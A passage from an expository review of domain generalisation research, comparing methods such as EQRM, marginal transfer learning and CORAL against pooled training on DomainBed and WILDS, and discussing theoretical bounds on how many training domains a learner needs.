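A health ministry that deploys a predictor with α = 0.95 at 1,000 hospitals accepts that about 50 of them may have a risk above the stated limit. QRM does not restrict how high the risk can be at those 50, which could all be rural hospitals with old scanners, and statistics cannot determine whether this is acceptable.

Eastwood and colleagues see α's interpretability as an advantage and suggest that medical users might specify it. To give α its intended meaning, they propose picking 100 American hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training at the desired α, and deploying to all American hospitals. α still has to be fixed before training.

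Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, object that the person who trains a model often isn't the person who uses it. An engineer with data from European hospitals may not know whether a doctor will use the software in Europe or elsewhere, or how cautious that doctor wants to be. In their framework, imprecise domain generalisation, the model takes an extra input λ between 0 and 1 that expresses aversion to risk, and the doctor sets it at deployment.

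The framework measures performance by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean risk over the worst 1 − λ share of domains. This is the average risk at λ = 0 and approaches the worst-case risk as λ approaches 1. CVaR depends on how bad the worst domains are, unlike a quantile. For predictor A at λ = 0.8, the worst fifth of the domains has risks of 0.90 and 0.10, so the CVaR is 0.50 and B is ranked better without any smoothing. But CVaR computed from the observed risks cannot exceed the largest of them, so it does not extrapolate as EQRM does. Singh and colleagues considered letting operators set a weight for each domain directly, but rejected this because operators might find the weights hard to interpret and favour domains that are easy to predict.

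Training has to produce a good predictor for every λ at once. The algorithm computes a gradient for each of several sampled values of λ and looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients. If this average is not zero, a sufficiently small step against it improves the objective for every λ. Training stops when no such step remains. The algorithm does not average the objective over a distribution of λ, because that would require the engineer to decide which values matter.

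Singh and colleagues also bound the excess risk when the engineer does not know the operator's λ. They assume that the combined risk is a linear function of the domain risks. CVaR, the measure used in the experiments, is not linear because the set of worst domains depends on the risks, so the bound does not apply to it.

In one experiment, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals, with the four seasons of one year as training domains and those of the next year as test domains. The researchers compared each model's CVaR at different values of λ with that of a model trained for the same λ, and recorded the largest amount by which it was higher. This gap was 4.81 for a model trained on average risk, 0.66 for one trained on worst-case risk and 0.42 for the adjustable model. The adjustable model thus protects against a wrong guess about the operator's preferences, though training for the worst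 case provided most of that protection.

On coloured digits, the adjustable model with λ = 0 was 95.8 per cent accurate in a domain of the common type, compared with 67.8 per cent for EQRM, but the operator has to know that the domain is of that type to achieve this. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may find it hard to state their risk aversion as a number, and that training for a continuous range of levels takes more computation. A simpler alternative would be to train EQRM at several levels and show the operator each predictor's estimated risk distribution.

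Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection to meta-distributions, citing the statistician Peter Walley's argument that a probability distribution over probability distributions reduces to a single distribution. Assuming a meta-distribution would then amount to assuming identically distributed data. This is right for average risk, because the average over domains equals the risk on one mixture of their patients. But a quantile over domains depends on which patients belong to the same hospital, and the mixture discards that information.

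## Do these methods beat ordinary training on pooled data?

Marginal transfer learning and EQRM both beat pooled training in the papers that introduced them. On DomainBed, the most widely used benchmark for domain generalisation, marginal transfer learning does about as well as pooled training, and EQRM does slightly better. The online game gives no alternative method to test, because its theorems support pooled training, in some cases with added noise.

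### What unlabelled data added in four experiments

Blanchard and colleagues compared their method with the same kernel machine trained without the marginal. Only their method can use the new domain's unlabelled inputs, so the comparisons measure how much using those inputs helps.

The first experiment used artificial data. In each domain, the points fill an ellipse whose long axis is tilted at a random angle between 45 and 135 degrees, and a point's label depends on which side of that axis it lies. The tilt determines the labels, so the data satisfy the condition of Lemma 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. The table gives marginal transfer learning's percentage error rates.

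| Points per training domain | 16 domains | 64 domains | 256 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 32 | 30.4 | 29.3 | 23.9 |
| 256 | 23.8 | 7.2 | 1.3 |

Extra domains help little when there are only eight points, because eight points barely show an ellipse's tilt. Pooling had an error rate between 49.1 and 50.4 per cent in all twelve settings, about the same as guessing.

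That figure is hard to reconcile with the published recipe for the data. The long axis is never more than 45 degrees from vertical, so a fixed vertical line through the centre puts most points of every domain on the correct side. If the ellipses are twice as long as they are wide, that line misclassifies only about 20 per cent of points on average, and a learner trained on the pooled data should be able to find it. Either the data followed a different recipe or something went wrong with the baseline. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn the map from marginals to classifiers, but it probably exaggerates the advantage over pooling.

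The other three experiments used more realistic data, in which the marginal is informative but does not determine the labels. In one, models predicted a clinician's score for the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings that patients made at home. There were 42 patients with about 200 recordings each, and seven of the patients served as test domains. The root-mean-square error of pooling was between 11.1 and 13.8 points in every setting. The error of marginal transfer learning was 7.1 with 30 training patients and 100 recordings from each, but 15.0 with only ten patients and 28 recordings from each, which was worse than any pooled result.

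The satellite data came from 50 simulated launches of two satellites, and the task was to tell which satellite had sent a signal. When both methods used all the data from each launch, marginal transfer learning had an average error rate of 4.6 per cent and pooling had 5.2 per cent, across training sets of 10, 20, 30 and 40 launches. With five examples per launch, pooling did slightly better (7.6 against 7.9 per cent). Blanchard and colleagues call the error of marginal transfer learning "much lower", which seems too strong for these figures.

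On the blood cells, marginal transfer learning had a lower error than pooling in all twenty settings with at least 1,024 cells per donor, by between 0.01 and 0.92 percentage points. With 20 training donors and 16,384 cells from each, it misclassified 8.63 per cent of cells, compared with 9.33 per cent for pooling. The algorithm used a linear kernel for the embedding, so it summarised each donor's marginal distribution only by the average of the cell measurements. A more detailed summary might have reduced the error further.

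The tables give no error bars, and there are few test domains in each case. The method's strongest result on real data comes from the voice recordings, which also show that it needs a fair number of domains before it beats ordinary training on pooled data.

### EQRM on digits, cameras and molecules

Eastwood and colleagues first tested EQRM on the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label well in training but is usually wrong in the new domain. Pooled training reached 27.9 per cent accuracy in the new domain, and group DRO reached 29.0 per cent. EQRM reached 53.4 per cent from random weights and 71.4 per cent from a network already trained on the pooled data. Pooled training on grey digits scored 72.1 per cent, so the second EQRM network had learned to ignore colour almost completely. But V-REx, the older method that penalises the variance of the risks, did equally well at 71.6 per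 cent.

The researchers used labelled data from the new domain to choose each method's settings, as is usual for this data set, and also to choose the range of settings to try. They acknowledge that this is not ideal. The result shows that EQRM can find the shape rule, but not that someone without such labels would know which level α to pick.

Two more tests used data sets from WILDS, a collection of ten data sets with real distribution shifts. In iWildCam, the task is to identify 182 animal species in photographs, and each camera trap is a domain. There are 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, enough to see how risk varies across test domains.

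| Method | Mean risk | Median risk | 0.90-quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

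CORAL penalises differences between domains in how the network's features vary together. EQRM trained at level 0.90 has the lowest 0.90-quantile, a third below that of pooled training, and level 0.99 has the best worst case. Training level and test quantile match less closely at lower levels. Level 0.50 does not give the best median, and level 0.25 does worse than pooled training even at the 0.25-quantile (0.46 against 0.42). Group DRO, which trains for the worst training camera, does worse than pooled training on the worst test camera.

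There are three reasons for caution. With 48 test cameras, the 0.90-quantile depends on the five or so hardest. The EQRM models also started from the finished pooled model, so the extra training may account for part of the gain. The risks are average losses rather than error rates (many exceed 1), and confident mistakes raise these losses sharply. A model can therefore reduce its worst losses by making less confident predictions, without identifying more animals correctly.

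The other data set, OGB-MolPCBA, concerns the properties of molecules. Its domains are groups of molecules with the same core structure, 44,930 for training and 43,793 for testing, with an average of 3.6 molecules each. EQRM at level 0.99 had a slightly higher mean risk than pooled training (0.053 against 0.051) and a much lower worst-case risk (7.16 against 16.04). However, the worst-case risk comes from a single test domain, which may contain only a handful of molecules. The 0.99-quantile of risk, which depends on hundreds of domains, was only slightly lower for EQRM (0.46 against 0.49).

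Only EQRM and pooled training can be compared on the molecules, because the published table has errors in the other methods' results. All seven quantiles for IRM and for group DRO are identical to those in the camera table. CORAL's quantiles don't fit its mean. If its 0.75-quantile were 1.23, as the table gives, a quarter of the domains would have a risk of at least 1.23 and the mean would be at least 0.3, but the table gives a mean of 0.055.

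### How DomainBed compares methods

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, and papers tested them with different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to compare them on equal terms. For each method and data set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Hide one domain and split the data of every other domain into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation.
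2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty, and train a network with each.
3. Select one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
4. Do this with each domain hidden in turn, then repeat the whole study twice more with new random choices.

Comparing fourteen methods on seven data sets this way meant training 58,000 networks. Two of the data sets are versions of the handwritten digits. On the other five, every method starts from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

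Step 3 can use any of three rules. Training-domain validation selects the network with the highest accuracy on the validation data of the training domains, which makes sense if the new domain resembles them. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn and tests each combination of settings on it, which suits domains that come from a meta-distribution. The third rule, called the oracle, selects by accuracy on labelled data from the hidden domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that it is not a valid way to benchmark methods. They argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule is an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

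The selection rule changes the result on the coloured digits. On DomainBed's version, which averages over three choices of hidden domain, V-REx beat pooled training by 67.0 to 57.8 per cent under the oracle rule. Under training-domain validation the scores were 51.8 and 51.5. When the hidden domain is the one with reversed colours, a network that relies on colour is about 85 per cent accurate on the training domains, and one that relies on shape about 75 per cent. Validation on those domains therefore selects the wrong network, however good the training method is.

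The next table gives percentage accuracies on the five larger data sets, under training-domain validation. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, TerraIncognita has images from camera traps at four locations, and DomainNet has six styles of image. The last column, calculated from the published results, is the average of the five data sets' lowest accuracies on any hidden domain.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average | Hardest domains |
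|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 48.8 |
| Marginal transfer | 77.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 45.6 | 40.6 | 62.9 | 48.8 |
| ARM | 77.6 | 85.1 | 64.8 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| Group DRO | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 60.7 | 48.0 |
| EQRM | 77.8 | 86.5 | 67.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 64.1 | 50.4 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 | 50.5 |

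Marginal transfer learning and ARM, the two methods here that use an extended input, both do worse on average than pooled training. This is unsurprising, because a learner has only three training domains on most of these data sets and five on DomainNet, far too few to learn how the right classifier changes with the marginal. Müller and colleagues also found that the domain of a PACS image can almost always be identified from that image alone, so a set of images adds almost no information. However, ARM was clearly better than pooled training on the coloured digits (56.2 against 51.5 per cent), where the frequencies of colours in a set of images provide information that a single image does not. Gupta and colleagues later found a similar advantage for ARM on handwriting from many writers.

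EQRM scores 0.8 points higher than pooled training, but Eastwood and colleagues ran only EQRM themselves and copied the other scores from the 2020 results. EQRM's largest gain, 1.7 points on TerraIncognita, is smaller than the standard error of the pooled score there. With the oracle rule, its lead across the four data sets other than DomainNet shrinks from 1.0 points to about 0.2. Eastwood and colleagues also drew α at random between 0.5 and 0.99, as they did other settings. With three training domains, α could not be interpreted as a share of new domains anyway.

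### Did averages hide the gains?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method in DomainBed beat pooled training by more than one point on average, and that no improvement was statistically significant. Averaged over all seven data sets, the accuracies were:

| Rule for choosing settings | Pooled training | Marginal transfer | ARM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
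| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" states that no method beats pooled training by more than one point under any model-selection rule, but CORAL is 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation. The general conclusion that these methods offer little advantage over pooled training holds up better than the exact limit. RSC, a method that trains a network while suppressing its most predictive features, had a published accuracy of 87.8 per cent on PACS, but it scored 85.2 under DomainBed's conditions, where pooled training scored 85.5.

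Later work sometimes puts the conclusion more strongly than Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that their result does not refute earlier work, since better implementations might still beat pooled training, and that a negative claim like theirs applies only to the setting where it was tested. They also pointed out that most of the methods can imitate pooled training, for example by setting a penalty to zero, which makes close scores likely.

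Eastwood and colleagues think these methods probably did produce gains that were "invisible through the lens of average performance". They propose reporting quantiles of risk over many test domains.

The objection is sound in principle. A method that improves results at the worst tenth of hospitals but slightly worsens them at the rest can have the same average as pooling, and may still be what a health ministry wants. DomainBed cannot test for this, because four to six domains are too few to estimate the distribution of risk. The results on the hardest domains, in the last column of the DomainBed table, are only a rough substitute, since a separate network is trained for each hidden domain. On these domains EQRM beats pooled training by 1.7 points, about twice its average lead, but CORAL gains just as much without specifically targeting the worst domains.

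The evidence that averages have hidden such gains is weaker. On the camera-trap data, EQRM's mean risk is also a quarter below that of pooled training, so an average would have revealed the improvement. Only the molecule results fit the argument, because EQRM has a slightly worse mean there but a better tail, and most of that difference lies in the single worst domain. Eastwood and colleagues measured quantiles only for EQRM and a few other methods, so we can't tell from their results whether the rest of DomainBed's methods had hidden gains.

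*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary results for two of the older methods, marginal transfer learning and group DRO. It uses five data sets in which some classes are much rarer than others. On four of them, each method had lower accuracy on the worst domain than pooled training did. Most of the differences are small, and the test domains may not have been new to the network. Pooled training scores 97.1 per cent on this version of PACS, which is hard to explain if the network had never seen the style of the test images.

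### Pretraining and leaked test information

The choice of network matters more than the choice of method. In DomainBed, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of pooled training on the five larger data sets from 58.0 to 63.3 per cent. No specialised method produces nearly as large a gain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, over four of these data sets, pooled training scored 59.8 per cent with ResNet-50 and 61.9 per cent with DeiT-S/16, a newer vision transformer. The latter score equals that of the best specialised ResNet-50 method it lists. However, a bigger or newer network may not help on a particular data set. On the camera traps, the transformer did five points worse.

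Pretraining also makes it unclear whether the hidden domains are really new. ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, and a benchmark's hidden domain is often a set of photographs of similar objects. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how much of the accuracy comes from ImageNet by comparing ordinary training, which adjusts the whole network, with training that adjusts only the last layer and so relies mainly on the pretrained features.

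| Hidden domain | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| OfficeHome, average of four | 67.9 | 65.5 |

Adjusting the whole network on the training domains helps a great deal for sketches, which look least like ImageNet, but not at all for photographs, and it does harm on OfficeHome. If learning from the training domains were what mattered, this adjustment should help throughout. A benchmark of this kind therefore partly rewards methods for preserving what the network had already learned, which is useful in practice but is not generalisation from the training domains to a new one.

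The advantage of training only the last layer disappeared when Yu and colleagues switched to networks pretrained on the same images without their labels. They therefore recommend using such networks, or training from scratch, to compare methods. When they retested ten methods with such networks, several changed rank, with RSC rising from seventh to second. CORAL's lead over pooled training was 2.1 points with one pretrained network and 0.1 with another. Group DRO ranked eighth with one of them and last with the other. The ten methods did not include marginal transfer learning, ARM or EQRM.

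SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, came first every time, beating ordinary training on pooled data by 2.0 to 3.3 points. It makes no special assumption about how domains are related, so its success supports training on pooled data more than it supports the theories of domain generalisation.

Test information can also leak through the choice of settings. Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a researcher gains by choosing settings on the hidden domain instead of on validation data. For one group of domains in NICO++, a data set of objects in different surroundings, the gain was 1.26 points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in DomainBed. The gain fell to 0.72 points when the same settings had to serve three hidden domains, so they recommend testing each trained network on several domains. Eastwood and colleagues also want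 tests on several domains, in order to measure the tail.

### What later studies have retested

Pooled training has improved since 2020. In *ERM++* (2023), Teterwak and colleagues changed how the training runs without changing what it minimises. They adjust only the final classifier for the first 500 steps, then the whole network, and average the network's weights from step 600 onwards. They also train on the full data, with none set aside for validation. According to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), such changes make pooled training a substantially stronger baseline. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining many trained networks, by averaging either their weights or their predictions, generally beats both pooled training and the specialised methods. This takes more computation, since its comparison combines 18 networks each time.

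A new method that beats the 2020 score for pooled training may therefore not beat pooled training as one would run it today. Many papers still compare against the 2020 score. Yeom and colleagues report an average over four DomainBed data sets of 73.0 per cent for their own method and 68.9 per cent for pooled training, but the pooled-training figure is the 2020 score. Their figures for marginal transfer learning and ARM are also the 2020 scores. Their figures on rare classes come from a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in 2022.

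The most recent results suggest that the answer still depends on what the network learned in pretraining. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method that beats pooled training by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed data sets when the pretrained network stays frozen. When the whole network was fine-tuned and the PACS photographs were the hidden domain, the method scored 95.0 per cent, pooled training 95.1 and IRM 95.2. The paper's explanation is that a network pretrained on ImageNet has almost nothing left to learn about photographs.

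No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained marginal transfer learning, ARM or EQRM against a modern version of pooled training. The closest retests are older and narrower. Gupta and colleagues retrained ARM on image data in 2023, and Singh and colleagues retrained EQRM on the coloured digits in 2024. A fair test would need at least dozens of training domains, and many test domains that the network's pretraining data does not in effect already cover. The camera-trap and molecule datasets in WILDS have enough training domains, but DomainBed's image collections do not.

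## How many training domains are enough?

Suppose a predictor fails at the worst 1 per cent of hospitals. If the training hospitals are independent random draws, the chance that N of them include none of that 1 per cent is 0.99^N, which first drops below 5 per cent at N = 299. Collecting more data from each hospital does not change this chance. With a million radiographs from each of six hospitals, a learner has a 5.9 per cent chance of having seen data from any of the worst 1 per cent of hospitals.

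Most benchmarks have far fewer than 299 domains. The counts below come from Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*. They include the test domains, so there are even fewer training domains.

| Data set | Domains | Chance that this many random draws include one of the worst 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita | 4 each | 3.9% |
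| Camelyon17 (hospitals) | 5 | 4.9% |
| DomainNet | 6 | 5.9% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 80 | 55.2% |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 323 | 96.1% |
| Amazon (reviewers) | 2,586 | Above 99.9% |

A sample of 299 random hospitals is enough to test a single predictor chosen in advance. If the predictor fails at more than 1 per cent of all hospitals, the test will reveal a failure with a probability of at least 95 per cent. A learner, however, picks its predictor after seeing the data, and a bad one may have passed by luck. With K candidates and N hospitals, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most K × 0.99^N. Keeping this bound below 5 per cent takes 986 hospitals for a thousand candidates and 1,673 for a million. Most classes of predictors are infinite, so the theory needs another way to measure their size.

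### One patient from each hospital

*Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to domains. A PAC learner must, with high probability, return a classifier whose error is within a small ε of the best in its class. Here, the learner receives N data sets, each from a domain drawn at random from the meta-distribution, and the classifier's error is averaged over all domains. The learner sees nothing from the new domain in advance and must run in polynomial time.

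With enough domains, achieving low average error is no harder than ordinary learning. The learner can keep the first patient from each hospital and discard the rest. These patients are independent draws from one distribution, the mixture of all hospitals, so the ordinary guarantee applies. If one of a thousand classifiers never errs, 986 hospitals with one labelled patient each are enough for an average error of at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation is the same as before, with a patient in place of a hospital. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) criticises a standard bound for letting the number of examples per domain fall to one as the number of domains grows, but one example per domain can be enough for average error.

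Discarding almost all the data is wasteful, so Garg and colleagues also define a stricter standard, dataset-efficient learning. Under this standard, the number of domains may depend on the confidence required and the complexity of the problem, but not on ε. For example, it must be possible to reach any accuracy with a fixed collection of hospitals, given enough patients at each. Meeting this standard takes extra assumptions, and Garg and colleagues find a set under which a simple feature-selection method succeeds.

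The method keeps only the features whose correlation with the label is at least β in every training domain, and trains on those. The theorem assumes that some robust features determine the label exactly, have the same distribution in every domain, and each have a correlation with the label above 1.1β. Every other feature is misleading, and its correlation must be below 0.9β in more than a tenth of domains. The probability that the method still keeps a given misleading feature after N domains is at most 0.9^N. If the learner measures correlations accurately, 89 domains are enough to eliminate up to 547 misleading features with 95 per cent confidence, however small ε is. If the correlation of each misleading feature fell below 0.9β in only 1 per cent of domains, the learner would need 926 domains.

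Garg and colleagues tested a variant of this method on telling faculty pages from student pages on computer science department websites. The training data had 711 pages from four universities and a vocabulary of 547 words. On pages from 100 other universities, the method generally made fewer errors than selecting words by their overall correlation with the label. It also exposed a strange clue, the token "19", which appeared because student pages at some universities had been downloaded at 7 p.m. and the files recorded the time. The theorem does not explain the method's success, since four universities are far fewer than 89.

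Two other results show that grouping data by domain can make learning computationally easier. In one, all hospitals share one true classifier, but each records wrong labels at its own rate, below one half. The learner trains a classifier at each hospital, uses it to correct the label of one held-out patient, and then learns from the corrected labels across hospitals. This works for any class of classifiers that an efficient algorithm can learn under a constant rate of label noise. When each patient has a separate error rate, Garg and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm even for simple classes.

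The other result concerns decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. It assumes that all the examples in a domain reach the same leaf, or endpoint, of an unknown tree, and therefore have the same label. For each domain with label 1, the learner records every feature value that its examples share, and it predicts 1 for new inputs that match any of these descriptions. With s leaves, k features, N domains and n examples in each, the expected error is less than

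$$\frac{s}{N}+\frac{2k}{n}.$$

The first term comes from leaves that no training domain reached, and the second from coincidences within a domain. With 20 leaves, 50 features, 1,000 domains and 10,000 examples per domain, the bound is 3 per cent. Unlimited examples per domain would only reduce it to 2 per cent. The assumption is very restrictive, since few hospitals have patients who all share the same diagnosis.

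### From average error to nearly every domain

A very low average error also limits the share of domains with high error. If the average is 0.3 per cent, at most 1 per cent of domains can have an error rate above 30 per cent. Often no predictor comes close to that average, and then a separate guarantee for individual domains is needed. Dwork and colleagues (2025) require a predictor whose error rate is at most t in at least a share α of domains. Quantile risk minimisation uses the same condition but fixes only α, while they fix both t and α and ask how many training domains are needed to find such a predictor.

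The main assumption is that the class contains a universal predictor, one whose error rate is at most u in almost every domain, where u is less than t. For example, it might be wrong for 20 per cent of patients everywhere, while the learner aims for at most 30 per cent. The only other assumption Dwork and colleagues make about how the domains are related is that they are random draws.

Their learner picks the predictor with the lowest error on the worst training domain, which is the objective of group DRO. It does not need to know t or u. Pooled training can fail at this task even with unlimited data. Suppose one predictor errs on 30 per cent of patients in every domain, and another makes no errors in half the domains but errs on 50 per cent of patients in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is only 25 per cent, even though its error exceeds the 30 per cent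 target in half of all domains.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues measure the size of an infinite class by counting the patterns of success and failure that its predictors can produce across domains. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups (one of which may be empty), some predictor in the class has an error rate below u on every domain in the first group and above t on every domain in the second. The domain shattering dimension G is the size of the largest set of domains the class can shatter.

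For example, suppose every patient has a severity score from 0 to 4, and the class contains four rules, which diagnose pneumonia when the score is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. At both hospital A and hospital B, 60 per cent of patients score 0 and are healthy. The other 40 per cent at hospital A score 2 and have pneumonia. At hospital B, 20 per cent score 1 and have pneumonia, and 20 per cent score 3 and are healthy.

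| Lowest score diagnosed as pneumonia | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% |

With u = 0.25 and t = 0.35, the four rules produce all four combinations of success and failure, so the class shatters the two hospitals. We cannot tell from a rule's success at A whether it works at B. Shattering three hospitals would take eight combinations, which four rules cannot produce, so G is 2. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because no rule can classify one patient as ill and another with a higher score as healthy.

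### An upper bound on the number of domains

Suppose the learner can estimate the error rate of every predictor in every training domain to within ε, and define G with u + 2ε in place of u. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains where the learner's predictor has an error rate above t is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{G\ln^2 N+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

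Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of domains needed is therefore proportional to G divided by the share of failures allowed. The theorem does not specify the constant, so we cannot use it to tell whether a particular study needs 300 hospitals or 3,000.

The proof extends the calculation that gave 299. It marks each predictor in each domain as good (below u + 2ε), bad (above t) or neither. The universal predictor does well in every training domain, and the learner's choice has an estimated worst-case error no higher than the universal predictor's, so it is good in all of them too. The remaining risk is that a predictor is good in all N training domains but bad in more than a share p of new ones. For a single predictor, the probability of this is at most (1 − p)^N. For an infinite class, it is enough to count the distinct patterns of good and bad marks on a finite sample of domains.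 That number grows roughly as N^{G ln N}, and its logarithm gives the term G ln²N.

The estimates also require enough labelled patients in each training domain, on the order of (d + ln(N/δ))/ε² for a class of VC dimension d. Extra domains raise this figure only slightly. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which studies predictors that can return several labels at once, combines the two levels similarly, dividing the permitted probability of failure among the training domains so that the estimates are accurate in all of them at once. When domains are not random draws, the number of labelled examples needed depends on the benchmark. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues study how far a relaxed benchmark can reduce that number.

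Eastwood and colleagues found that group DRO did worse than pooled training on the hardest test camera. This does not contradict the theorem, because a large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which makes its training error a poor estimate of its risk in the training domains.

### What a universal predictor requires

The assumption of a universal predictor is strong. The two kinds of clinic that record opposite labels for the same images violate it, since every predictor is wrong at least half the time at one of them. Even a very rare hospital type with random labels would raise u to one half, because u must hold in all domains except a set of probability zero. Whenever such a hospital appeared in the training data, no predictor could do well in the worst case, and the learner might ignore differences between predictors in all the other domains.

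The assumption is partly testable, however. The proof uses it only to ensure that the learner finds a predictor that is good in every training domain. If the learner has found one, and its error estimates are accurate, the guarantee for new domains follows from the random draws and the size of G. A hospital network therefore doesn't have to assume beforehand that a universal predictor exists, but it does have to know something about G, which Dwork and colleagues acknowledge is generally difficult to compute.

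### How the dimension relates to VC dimension

Similar domains make G small. If the family has only one domain, G is at most 1, however complex the predictors are. More generally, suppose every hospital closely resembles one of five representatives, in the following sense. If a predictor's error rate is at most t at either the hospital or its representative, its error rates at the two differ by at most half the gap between t and u. Then G is at most 5, even for a neural network with a VC dimension in the millions. More than five training hospitals may still be needed, because the upper bound divides G by the permitted share of failures.

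In the other direction, G can exceed the VC dimension d, but not by much. Dwork and colleagues prove that

$$G = O\!\left(d\,\ln\frac{1}{t-u}\right),$$

and that some classes reach this order. The gap matters because a rule's error rate can alternate between slightly below and slightly above a threshold as its cut-off score rises. More alternations produce more patterns but leave smaller differences between them. For rules with a single cut-off, which have a VC dimension of 1, their construction shatters four domains with a gap of 0.01 and seven with a gap of 0.001.

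So for any fixed, nonzero gap, a class that contains a universal predictor and is learnable from examples in the ordinary sense is also learnable from randomly drawn domains. This guarantee doesn't cover matching the universal predictor exactly, because the gap would then be zero.

### Why fewer domains are not enough

Dwork and colleagues also prove that, for any learner, the share of domains on which it fails is at least of order (G + ln(1/δ))/N, as long as this is below 1. This lower bound differs from the upper bound by only a factor of about ln²N.

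The proof puts most of the probability on an uninformative domain where every predictor in the class is right. It spreads the rest over G domains that the class shatters, each with two possible versions. Any predictor fails on at least one version of each domain, and seeing the other domains does not reveal which version is real. A learner that has seen fewer than half of these G domains is therefore likely to fail on too many of the others.

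The bounds match less closely than they appear to. If u is 0.2 and t is 0.3, the upper bound applies to a learner that aims for an error rate of at most 30 per cent, but the lower bound applies only to targets below 22.2 per cent, so a learner that aims for 30 per cent might need fewer domains. The construction also adds domains to the original family, including versions with reversed labels, and for some families the lower bound is false without these additions. For instance, if no input occurs in more than one domain and the class is flexible enough, one predictor can be best in every domain, and a learner that knows the family could return it without any training data.

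### Do too few domains explain the benchmark results?

Wang and colleagues use a lower bound to explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found so little benefit from specialised methods. They consider a learner that knows each of its N training domains completely. Its excess error is its average error minus that of the best classifier for the mixture of all domains. For a class of VC dimension d and N ≥ d, their theorem states that in the hardest case the expected excess error is at least

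$$\frac{1}{54}\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}.$$

At this rate, halving the error takes four times as many domains. But since N is at least d, the bound never exceeds 1/54, or about 1.9 percentage points. It therefore cannot explain failures like the one on coloured digits, where pooled training scored more than 40 points below the shape rule.

The proof also has a gap. It limits what the learner can find out from one labelled input per domain, but the theorem allows the learner to know every domain completely. In the case that Wang and colleagues construct, such a learner could take a majority vote over the domains at each input, and its expected excess error would be at most 0.74/N, whatever the number of inputs. With 1,000 domains, that is less than 0.1 percentage points. The theorem's rate still holds in a simpler hard case, where every patient in a domain has the same input and label. Unlimited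 data from one such domain gives no more information than one labelled example, so the classical lower bounds for N examples apply to N domains.

They trained nine methods on coloured digits, using up to 192 training domains. In each training domain, colour matched the label at a random rate between 0 and 1. In the test domain, colour was unrelated to the label. The table gives percentage accuracies under training-domain validation.

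| Training domains | Pooled training | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 65.9 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

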